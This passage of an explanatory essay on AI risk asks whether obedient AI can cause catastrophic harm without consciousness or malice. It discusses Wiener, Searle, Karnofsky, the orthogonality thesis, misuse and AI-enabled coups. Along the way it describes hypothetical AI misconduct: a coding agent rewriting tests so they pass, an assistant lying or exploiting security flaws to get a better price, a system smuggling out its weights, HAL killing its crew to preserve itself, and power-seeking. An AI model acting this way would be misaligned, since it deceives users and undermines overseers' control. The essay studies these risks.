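# Whether instruction-following AI can cause serious harm without hostility or consciousness

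## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants carry out tasks that people request in ordinary language. Many researchers who study the dangers of these systems hold that one could cause serious harm even if it were not conscious, were not hostile to people and had no goal of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that such harm does not require the assumptions made in popular accounts, which tend to start from a machine that becomes conscious, turns on its makers and decides to destroy them. They argue that the danger depends on what a system can do, what its operators let it do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it.

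A person can accept or reject separately the claims that an AI system is conscious, that it is hostile, and that it has goals of its own. Phenomenal consciousness means subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Hostility means wanting people to be harmed for its own sake. A goal of the system's own is one that does not come from its instructions, and it is a hidden goal if the system's users do not know about it.

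The claim that a system can cause harm without a goal of its own is stronger than the claim that it can do so without hostility, because hostility is itself a kind of goal. A system with no wish to hurt anybody might still pursue an aim that its makers never intended and hurt the people in its way. Consciousness is a separate matter. A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate, but few people suppose that it experiences anything. The Sienickis also distinguish goal-directed behaviour from conscious intention, and add that the distinction does not determine whether a particular system is conscious.

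Saying that hostility is not required also differs from saying that it is unlikely to be involved. A single house fire caused by faulty wiring proves that house fires do not require arson, but it does not show what share of fires arsonists set. In the same way, one clear case of harm by an obedient system would show that hostility is unnecessary, but not whether most of the serious harm to come will involve systems with aims of their own. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually all intellectual work. They expect catastrophic risks both from AGI that pursues the wrong goals and from AGI that faithfully serves the wrong people. A researcher who mostly fears disobedient machines can therefore accept all three claims.

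### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. The paper, published in *Science*, was a version of a lecture he gave in December 1959. He pointed out that machines work faster than people can follow, so an operator may learn too late that a machine should have been switched off. Machines also carry out their goals exactly as stated. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns push-button warfare from a war game may win on points while the country is destroyed, if the game's rules for winning do not match what the country wants.

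Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The factory in this example has no wishes about bottles. Wiener also worried that intelligent machines would not obey. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Researchers are still divided between this fear and the other one in his four-page article, that machines will do exactly what people tell them.

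The computer scientist Arthur Samuel took the opposite view in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but the owner of the bottle factory is still ruined by his own stated intention. Later writers found much of the trouble in subsidiary intentions. The thesis of instrumental convergence concerns these intentions, and holds that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or staying in operation.

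### Instructions, intentions and values

An instruction-following AI is a system whose behaviour depends on what its user or operator asks, rather than on a fixed aim of its own. The same chatbot can write a letter of complaint to a landlord for one person and a birthday poem for the next, whereas a chess program plays for checkmate whoever uses it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

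People rarely put everything they want into words. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday does not want three changes and a night in an airport. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes alignment with a person's instructions from alignment with intentions, with preferences and with values, and warns that even expressed intentions may be inadequate in some situations.

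An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what a particular person or group wants, whatever that is. Much of the later literature takes this idea from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which says that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose the system buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour, because the system was trying to get H what H wanted and was mistaken about what that was. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, stresses that an intent-aligned system therefore needs something like a hypothesis about H's wishes, and that merely sharing H's taste in fruit would not be enough.

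The definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. Christiano's aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) presents this as an advantage, since such a system's errors would not be malicious. The lack of malice may well rule out the worst behaviour, but it does not limit the damage a mistake can do.

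Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". What a system is trying to do is not necessarily the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not spend their lives maximising it. According to *Alignment of Language Agents*, nobody knows how to express intent mathematically, and asking the system what it intends would not help much because nobody would know whether to trust the answer. Words such as "trying" and "wants" are therefore loose descriptions of AI, and using them does not imply that the system has an inner life.

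Value alignment means acting on good values, even when the person giving instructions wants something else. If a user asks for false reviews to ruin a neighbour's café, an intent-aligned system writes them, while a value-aligned system declines. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that serving the operator's intent is not enough, because some users mean harm and because blindly following what an operator wants can cause harm as a byproduct. Value alignment also requires deciding whose values to use, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that acknowledging that values are central provides no framework for choosing among them.

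Misuse is harm in which a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI helps carry it out, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing email that pretends to be from the victim's bank. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its designers or users intended. For example, a customer-service bot scored on how many complaints it closes is misaligned if it closes them without answering them. The cause is a specification failure, a stated objective that omits something its author cared about.

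Writers draw the line between misuse and misalignment in different places. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with "human intentions or values". The bank email matches the fraudster's intentions but conflicts with nearly everyone's values, so it could be counted as misalignment or not under this definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This excludes harm the developer intends, which matters for arguments about AI and the concentration of power. They reserve misalignment for systems that "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent, where knowing is defined very broadly and includes biases learned in training. If the system causes harm unknowingly,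 they call it a mistake. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify harms by who bears primary responsibility, and they count a system as misaligned even if it works exactly as programmed but doesn't do what people wanted. An incident that Shah, Irpan and colleagues call a mistake can therefore be misalignment under Grey and Segerie's definition.

### Four ways an instruction can end in harm

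It helps to sort cases by how the instruction relates to the harm, which is usually easier to establish than what a system knew.

| Route to harm | Example | Is the system trying to do what the person wants? | Does it need a goal of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful instruction obeyed | A fraudster asks for a convincing email from a bank and gets it | Yes | No |
| A careless instruction obeyed to the letter | Wiener's factory makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt | It follows the words; the wish behind them may play no part | No |
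| A reasonable instruction carried out on a false belief | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | Yes | No |
| An instruction overridden in pursuit of a score or another aim | A coding agent, told to repair a program and leave its tests alone, rewrites the tests so that they pass | No, or only in part | Disputed |

The power-grid case comes from Shah and colleagues, who classify it as a mistake. The grid operator asked for the right thing, but the agent lacked a relevant fact. In the bottle factory case, the owner's request was incomplete.

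No row requires consciousness or hostility, though either could be present in any of them. It is harder to say whether a row requires goals. The coding agent behaves as if passing the tests mattered more than the instruction, but its trainers may have chosen to score it on passing tests, and a score that people chose is not obviously the system's own goal. The Sienickis also caution that training a system with rewards does not establish that it tries to maximise reward once in use. The agent's edit is also an out-of-scope action, which is an unpermitted step taken in pursuit of an assigned task. Such a step can equally come from a hidden goal or from too much zeal for the task.

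The table also shows that intent alignment would prevent only some of these harms. A system that tried to do what its user wanted would not override him, and it would often ask the factory owner how many bottles he could sell. But it would still write the fraudster's email and overload the line. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the most capable systems, if fully aligned, would serve people with "thoughtless or even malicious goals" as well as anyone else.

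Real cases will often fit more than one row. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company that holds them.

### From serious harm to the end of humanity

The Sienickis, in their October 2026 paper, sort risks by what drives the harm. In AI-driven risk, a system's own sequence of decisions contributes substantially to the harm. In AI-enabled risk, the system increases what a harmful user can do. This increase is called uplift, and it is hard to interpret without a stated baseline, such as comparable users with ordinary search tools and no AI. Sociotechnical risk arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact, and it can occur without a malicious person or a misaligned system. For example, several firms may each cut their testing because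 they expect their rivals to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

These classes overlap, and they divide cases differently from the table. If the grid agent burns out a line because the utility never gave it the maintenance records, the harm is AI-driven, since the agent's decision caused it, and also sociotechnical, since the utility's arrangements made it possible.

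How bad the harm gets is another question. Grey and Segerie distinguish local harms, of which the AI Incident Database has documented more than 1,000 actual or near cases, from catastrophes that affect something like a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and from existential risks, which do not. The Sienickis divide the last group into three endpoints:

- Human extinction, when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would fall short of it.
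- Irreversible civilisational collapse, when people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent human disempowerment, when humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic means of regaining it. People could be numerous and prosperous throughout.

Evidence of serious harm is not yet evidence of any of these, because each requires much more to go wrong. In the Sienickis' illustrative sequence, a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome then becomes permanent. Every step needs its own argument. People are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would still need another mechanism to reach everyone.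 A long failure to recover also doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

They also write the point as a sum of probabilities:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. The Sienickis give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten, the first term is one in a hundred when Q is 90 per cent and one in ten thousand when Q is 99.9 per cent. A fraud, a cyberattack or a blackout may be good reason to raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe, but it gives very little evidence about Q, which depends on what survivors could still do.

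The last term covers gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any single disaster. The number of recorded accidents can neither establish this possibility nor rule it out.

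## Arguments about whether danger requires consciousness or malice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more intelligent than people might one day destroy them. John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley, replied in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014) that a computer cannot be malicious because it is not conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the main passages of Searle's reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

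Searle argues that if people fear a maliciously motivated machine, the motive has to be real, and that only a conscious being has real motives. A computer manipulates symbols by following rules, which in his view is not enough to produce a mind. He concludes that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Engineers can make them behave as if they had a psychology, but they don't have one. Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had played chess, on the grounds that a player has to be conscious of such things as a knight threatening his queen, and Deep Blue was not conscious of anything.

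Searle may well be right that a machine without consciousness can't be malicious. Hostility requires wanting something for its own sake, and it is doubtful that something with no experiences can do that. But his conclusion that superintelligent computers killing people "all by themselves" are not a real danger also assumes that a machine acting by itself can do harm only if it has real motives.

Searle also grants that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised. Those robots would be dangerous without being conscious. *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, a blog post about the review, interprets him as making an exception for misuse in general, as with fire or nuclear reactions. So Searle does not dispute that an obedient machine can carry out a harmful instruction, and his argument concerns only harm that nobody asked for.

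### Evolution and the wish to dominate

Other sceptics, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, do not rely on consciousness. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover give machines the psychology of an alpha male. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes the occasional despot or psychopathic killer to natural selection in one species of primate, and sees no reason why a machine should have the same traits.

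The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which *Scientific American* published in 2019. They write that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, that helps an animal pursue its goals, but that the goals come from instincts produced by natural selection. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need of a survival instinct. They also use other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, but that is because only the strongest get to mate.

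LeCun and Zador go further than Searle by arguing that even a sentient AI would lack the drive to take over the world. But they think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and imagine a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots that stay under human command. They therefore accept that machines could do immense harm while obeying orders.

The animals show that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate, but not that a machine would need that urge to push people aside. MIRI compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them because it is better at getting food and space. The website Human Progress, which defends the argument from evolution, prefers to compare AI with domesticated animals because people shape it to be cooperative and safe, though it warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled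 competition. The comparisons lead to opposite conclusions, and which one fits better depends on how reliably developers can shape their systems' behavior.

### How a program can have an aim

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain how a machine can have an aim without having feelings. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he writes that Deep Blue calculates what might follow from each available move and how the move might fit into a longer plan. The more likely a plan is to end in checkmate, the more likely the computer is to make the moves that belong to it. In this sense, Deep Blue aims for checkmate. Karnofsky uses the word "aim" for any system that selects its choices, calculations and plans to reach a particular state of the world, because he hopes it sounds less human than "goal" or "motivation".

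The definition does not mention experience. A reader who agrees with Searle that Deep Blue doesn't literally play chess can still expect to lose to it. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. They would care which outcomes the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but not much about whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

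The definition also doesn't count things like rivers as agents, because they reach the sea without comparing routes and choosing one that gets there.

Karnofsky then replaces the chess computer with an AI assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments from a bank account. The user types, "Please buy me a great TV for a great price." The assistant's possible moves now include emailing people, making phone calls and writing programs. It might get a lower price by lying to a seller or exploiting a security flaw. Either could be a good move in the way that sacrificing a bishop can be, and neither would require the assistant to be angry with the seller. Karnofsky expects AI companies to notice and stop such behaviour when it is open, and he worries more about the misbehaviour they fail to notice.

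Karnofsky adds that the assistant's aim might be a high satisfaction score from its user rather than a good television. Watching it buy one television would not show which aim it has, because both would lead to the same purchase. An aim in his sense can be used to predict behaviour, but it can be hard to identify from outside.

In a reply to Rodney Brooks and others, quoted by MIRI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how an AI system can do harm without consciousness or malice. Brooks, a roboticist, had written that AI was a tool and not a threat, because nobody would soon be able to build a machine capable of malevolence. Russell worried mainly about how good a machine might become at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will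 often set the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program that plans deliveries to save time and fuel might send every lorry down one residential street at four in the morning, because its objective leaves out noise.

MIRI gives the real example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective code made millions of automated trades over 45 minutes. The software caused serious harm without malice on anyone's part, though it did little or no planning. Deep Blue planned very well but could affect only a chessboard. If Searle is right about what Deep Blue lacked, it shows that a machine can plan without conscious experience. Bostrom's scenario needs a machine that combines planning with wide effects. These examples don't show that such a machine is coming, but they give no reason to think that it would have to be conscious.

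Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper about international relations. The three risks are that a country racing to build AGI might be overtaken by a rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They call it "a common misconception" that misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat. They point out that developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, whether or not the systems strategise consciously as people do.

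They limit this claim to subjective experience, which is only one sense of "consciousness". A system that plans must be able to use the results of one calculation in the next. Philosophers call something like this access consciousness, meaning that information is available to guide reasoning and action. The cognitive scientist Rufin VanRullen says in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) that most recent AI systems trivially have something like it. People who feel sure that a planning machine must be conscious may be thinking of access consciousness, which a machine can have without feeling anything.

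### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's level of intelligence and its final aims can vary independently. A final aim is one that the system pursues as an end in itself. According to the thesis, a highly intelligent machine could in principle have almost any final aim, such as calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips.

Karnofsky argues that a machine clever enough to outwit everybody could still pursue a goal as trivial as making paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect such a machine to realize that the goal isn't worthwhile. He replies that plenty of clever people devote themselves to fame or sex. In his view, natural selection produced a species that could do a great deal with the world and whose members choose "pretty random aims".

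Pinker, LeCun and Zador already accept most of the thesis. They argue that intelligence supplies means, not goals, and infer that a clever machine need not want to rule people. Bostrom infers that it need not care about people either, and both inferences are sound. The disagreement is about means. MIRI grants Pinker's point about final aims but answers that, by instrumental convergence, even a machine that only calculated pi would often have reason to acquire resources and remove threats. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill will towards the ants.

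Some philosophers reject the thesis, or at least its more pessimistic implications. Rendall and colleagues mention a suggestion that superintelligent AI might pursue the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. This assumes that sufficiently intelligent beings converge on the same moral insights, which is contested. A machine might also recognise those insights and not act on them, as people often do.

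The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and aims are possible, so it does not predict which aims real systems will have. AI developers try to shape those aims, and whether they succeed depends on training methods, not on the concept of intelligence. Some aims would also be harmless even in a powerful machine. Karnofsky's examples include sitting in a chair for five minutes and winning a chess championship "fair and square". He doubts that developers who train systems for ambitious tasks will end up with aims like these, but he admits that he has not defended this point as tightly as he could.

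### Where consciousness could still matter

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that, at least to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence alone. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its abilities. The result would be a conscious system about as intelligent as a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot, and it would pose little threat to civilisation. The argument applies equally to a far more capable machine, because the wand would not increase its abilities either. It therefore holds even if, as some readers will think, the comparison underrates current systems.

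VanRullen quotes a similar thought experiment from Russell. Someone analyses a computer program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. They then learn that the program will also be conscious. Russell says this should not change their prediction.

VanRullen is surely right about this case, but he stipulates what the program will do. In practice, engineers would have to change a program to make it conscious, if they could do so at all, and the change might alter its behaviour. In *Scientists on ‘urgent’ quest to explain consciousness as AI gathers pace*, the neuroscientist Axel Cleeremans says that creating consciousness, even by accident, would raise "immense ethical challenges and even existential risk". VanRullen also discusses several ways in which consciousness could affect the danger indirectly.

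A conscious machine might be safer because it could feel empathy. VanRullen quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls computers without this capacity "sociopaths". At least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk. VanRullen regards consciousness as necessary for empathy but not sufficient, and he observes that conscious humans are responsible for nuclear proliferation and global warming.

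Consciousness might also turn out to be necessary for advanced abilities such as general reasoning or forming new concepts. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. If it is correct, making unconscious systems larger will eventually stop making them more capable, and companies will have to build consciousness into their machines, knowingly or not, to improve them further. The most dangerous machines would then all be conscious. This would support a version of the claim that danger requires consciousness, though not Searle's version, because consciousness would matter for the machine's abilities, not for whether its motives were real. It would also apply only to harms that need those abilities, which Knight Capital's loss did not.

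It is hard to see how anyone could currently test whether reasoning requires consciousness. An AI system that reasoned well might show that it doesn't, or the system might itself be conscious. VanRullen argues that today's systems are not conscious because they learn words mainly from their relations to other words, without grounding in perception and action, but he admits that his assumptions are unproven. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that current language models are undoubtedly conscious. VanRullen answers that even if Hinton is right, human extinction did not immediately follow.

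Suffering could give a machine a reason to turn on people. VanRullen describes a situation in which people refuse to believe that a conscious AI is conscious and treat it as a mindless tool. An advanced system might then wipe out humanity "not because it is conscious, but because it is conscious and mistreated". This is the closest the serious literature comes to the machine revolts seen in films. The machine's experiences would have to be good or bad for it, which need not be true of every form of consciousness, and the bad ones would have to affect its behavior. Like any other machine, it would also have to be capable of serious damage. Suffering is therefore an additional route to harm, alongside those that don't involve it.

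People's beliefs about machine consciousness can matter even if no machine is conscious. VanRullen warns that users who wrongly think a chatbot has feelings could harm themselves or others to serve its supposed interests. The same belief could make people reluctant to switch a system off. *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike*, an essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that people are responsible for the welfare of anything conscious, especially if they created it. It also suggests that future language models may seem so convincing that people cannot help believing they are conscious. An operator who shared Metzinger's view and believed a malfunctioning system was conscious might hesitate to shut it down for the same reason he would hesitate to put down a dog, even if the system felt nothing and did not resist.

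These last two problems need opposite remedies. If people are too ready to see feelings in chatbots, they need convincing that the feelings are only apparent, but if they are mistreating conscious machines, they need convincing that the feelings are real. VanRullen notes that nobody can yet measure which situation applies to a given system.

### Does the debate delay action?

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), an essay published by the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the consciousness debate is itself harmful, because people who take AI seriously as a danger only once it is conscious may be slow to deal with problems that are already widespread. The essay attributes these problems, which include financial instability and online radicalisation, to machines that carry out badly chosen objectives.

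The argument is right that if harm does not require consciousness, a regulator who waited for proof of consciousness would wait too long. But the essay offers little evidence that people actually delay for this reason. It names no law, agency or politician that has put off a decision because machines were not yet conscious. It does discuss the circuit breakers that financial markets use to halt abnormal trading, but these work without anyone having to consider whether trading algorithms are conscious. Commercial pressure or disagreement about the size of the risk could equally delay action.

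Most of its examples also don't match its description of them. It presents a flash crash, YouTube's recommendations and military drones as cases in which systems removed obstacles to a goal, "including humans". By its own account, the trading algorithms pursued speed and profit, and YouTube's system promoted controversy to keep people watching, but neither removed anyone. Only the drones fit the description, since they might disable a communication link that blocks their mission, and that example comes from simulations.

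The essay's title refers to HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Brookings describes HAL as killing its crew out of obedience to its mission, while LeCun and Zador describe the killings as self-preservation. Both readings fit the plot, since a computer that is switched off cannot complete its mission. A better mission statement might fix one problem and not the other, so someone deciding how to protect the crew would need to know which reading was right, but not whether HAL was conscious.

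The consciousness debate also has some practical importance. Brookings treats moral status as an important but separate question, whereas VanRullen's examples show how mistaken beliefs about it could lead to harm. He still agrees with Brookings that monitoring what advanced systems can do and working to align them should come first.

### Possible and likely

The arguments from Deep Blue onwards show that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or malicious. They do not establish how often such systems will appear or what goals they will have.

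Karnofsky does make a claim about likelihood, but it depends on much more than his definition of an aim. He argues that disaster is more likely than not if developers build extraordinarily powerful AI by trial-and-error training, keep pushing it to be more autonomous and ambitious, and take no specific countermeasures. He concedes that "there's an awful lot going on in those assumptions". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out similar premises, including that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal and that training will generally produce unintended goals. A person could accept the whole reply to Searle and still reject both of these premises. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise present their argument about power-seeking as conditional, and say it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

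Surveys have found wide disagreement about the risk. In an informal one cited by Karnofsky, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the goodness of the future below 5 per cent, and others put it above 95 per cent. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These figures record opinions, not observations of AI systems. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it gave little basis for certainty either that the existential risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI is large or that there is no such risk.

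## Arguments that an obedient AI is itself dangerous

Even sceptics such as Searle and LeCun accepted that people could do great harm with machines that obey them. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, uses this point to oppose intent alignment itself. He argues that if engineers succeed in making AGI that does what its operators want, they will have created a different kind of catastrophic risk.

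### Power for whoever gives the orders

The argument has four premises:

1. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is.
2. An intent-aligned AGI would be far more capable than any person, so it would make its operators extremely powerful.
3. Sooner or later, some operator will want something terrible.
4. Nobody else will be strong enough to stop that operator.

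It follows that somebody will eventually use aligned AGI to bring about a catastrophe, which could be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

The first premise is true by definition. The second depends on how capable the system is and who else has one. Friederich has in mind AI that makes scientific and technological breakthroughs without human help, and operators with a near-monopoly on it. A chatbot that does whatever its user asks satisfies the first premise but not the second, because other people have the same chatbot.

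Friederich's third premise concerns how long the risk lasts. He imagines well-meaning first operators using AGI to reduce poverty or deal with climate change, but power might corrupt them, and other people will eventually take their place. He uses Bostrom's distinction between a transition risk, which arises while the world moves from one condition to another, and a state risk, which lasts as long as the condition does. Misaligned AGI is mostly a transition risk, since the danger would nearly vanish once engineers knew how to align AGI and did so, whereas aligned AGI is mostly a state risk, because somebody could misuse it at any time.

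Small annual risks add up. If the chance of catastrophic misuse stayed at 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be about 63 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year as institutions adapted, the total chance would level off at about 18 per cent. Friederich says that operators would "almost certainly" exploit their power in the end, so he needs a reason to think that the danger would not shrink.

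Friederich's reason is the fourth premise, that AGI would weaken the people who might otherwise restrain its operators. A dictator could use it for surveillance at home and military superiority abroad, and perhaps for research to extend his own life, which would postpone the struggle to succeed him. He might also give the system so much freedom to deal with his enemies that he could no longer take it back, leaving an obedient machine in charge on its owner's instructions. Friederich calls each of these scenarios extremely speculative and bases his argument on the likelihood that some serious misuse will happen, not on any one of them.

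Friederich considers several remedies and finds none very promising. Rival operators might keep each other in check, as nuclear powers do, but everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an AGI could attack in ways that its owner could plausibly deny. A country could also reserve the most powerful systems for elected leaders and legally limit what they may do with them. Friederich compares this to having a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law and so will not uphold those limits. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence, goes further and argues that the result would be a de facto global dictatorship whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the first system. This follows only if one superintelligent system could defeat everybody else combined, including their AI.

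Friederich proposes building AGI that no individual can command. He compares it to a constitutional court, or to a university system whose norms of academic freedom help it resist politicians who want to use it. Such an AGI would need its own goals to resist a takeover, and he accepts that unplanned preferences might come with them, perhaps about whether people should live in big cities. The proposal gives up obedience and takes on the risk that many other researchers fear most. If those preferences turned out to be dangerous, the AGI's ability to resist a dictator could also let it resist repair by its makers.

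### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combine Friederich's argument with the older worry about misaligned AGI. They call the result the AGI alignment dilemma because developers seem to face a catastrophe whether or not they succeed in aligning AGI.

They then argue that the definition of "aligned" does not by itself imply that aligned AGI is dangerous. If the system serves only the goals of one company's board, it gives no weight to anyone else, and the board can use it against them. But the system could also serve the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally. That would leave nobody for it to disregard, so an argument that relies only on the definition of alignment fails.

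A system that serves everybody cannot simply do what each person asks, because people want conflicting things. Tenants, for example, want lower rents and landlords want higher ones. Somebody has to decide how the system should weigh their wishes. Such a system is closer to a value-aligned AI than to an obedient one, and it would have to refuse many of its users.

Alignment can also be partial, or fixed at one moment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match its user's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the user's goals change. Suppose a president acquires a statically aligned system in January and decides in June to cancel the next election. The system would still have his January goals and might be no use to him, whereas a dynamically aligned system would support the new plan. But static alignment reintroduces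 the risk of misalignment, since people also change their minds for good reasons and would want the system's goals to change too.

The paper's main argument for the dilemma concerns the techniques that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Constitutional AI replaces many of those people with another AI system that judges answers against written principles. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. Each of these techniques could also serve bad ends, such as making a model loyal to a criminal, and the inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that their work would make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

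Companies also use these techniques to make models refuse harmful requests, which ought to reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that users keep finding ways around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can remove them. They add that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous, because a would-be dictator could not get it to carry out a plan. Anyone who can type a prompt can try to get around a model's refusals, but retraining the model usually requires the developer's permission or a copy of the weights.

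This argument shows that alignment makes large-scale misuse possible, but not that each improvement in alignment does more harm than good. That depends partly on how much a compliant system adds to what an attacker could already do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative and note that they looked at only a few techniques. They also list measures that should reduce both misuse and misalignment, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release.

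### The people a coup needs

Would-be dictators often fail because the people they depend on refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle. They point out that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. If obedient machines did these jobs, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

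As a hypothetical example, suppose a plot needs 100 people, each of whom has a 0.1 probability of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them comply is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If AI systems that never refuse replace 95 of them, the plot needs only five people to comply, and the probability that they all do is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The independence assumption makes the human check look much stronger than it is, because an officer deciding whether to join a coup will look at what the other officers are doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups often succeed by creating the impression that success is inevitable. Suppose the plot looks unstoppable half the time, when each person refuses with probability 0.01, and shaky the other half, when each refuses with probability 0.19. The average probability of refusal is still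 0.1, but the chance that nobody refuses can be much higher than if each person decided independently.

| How people decide | Probability that all 100 people comply | Probability that all five comply, with obedient systems in the other 95 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00003 | 0.59 |
| According to whether the plot looks unstoppable | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Everybody does what everybody else does | 0.90 | 0.90 |

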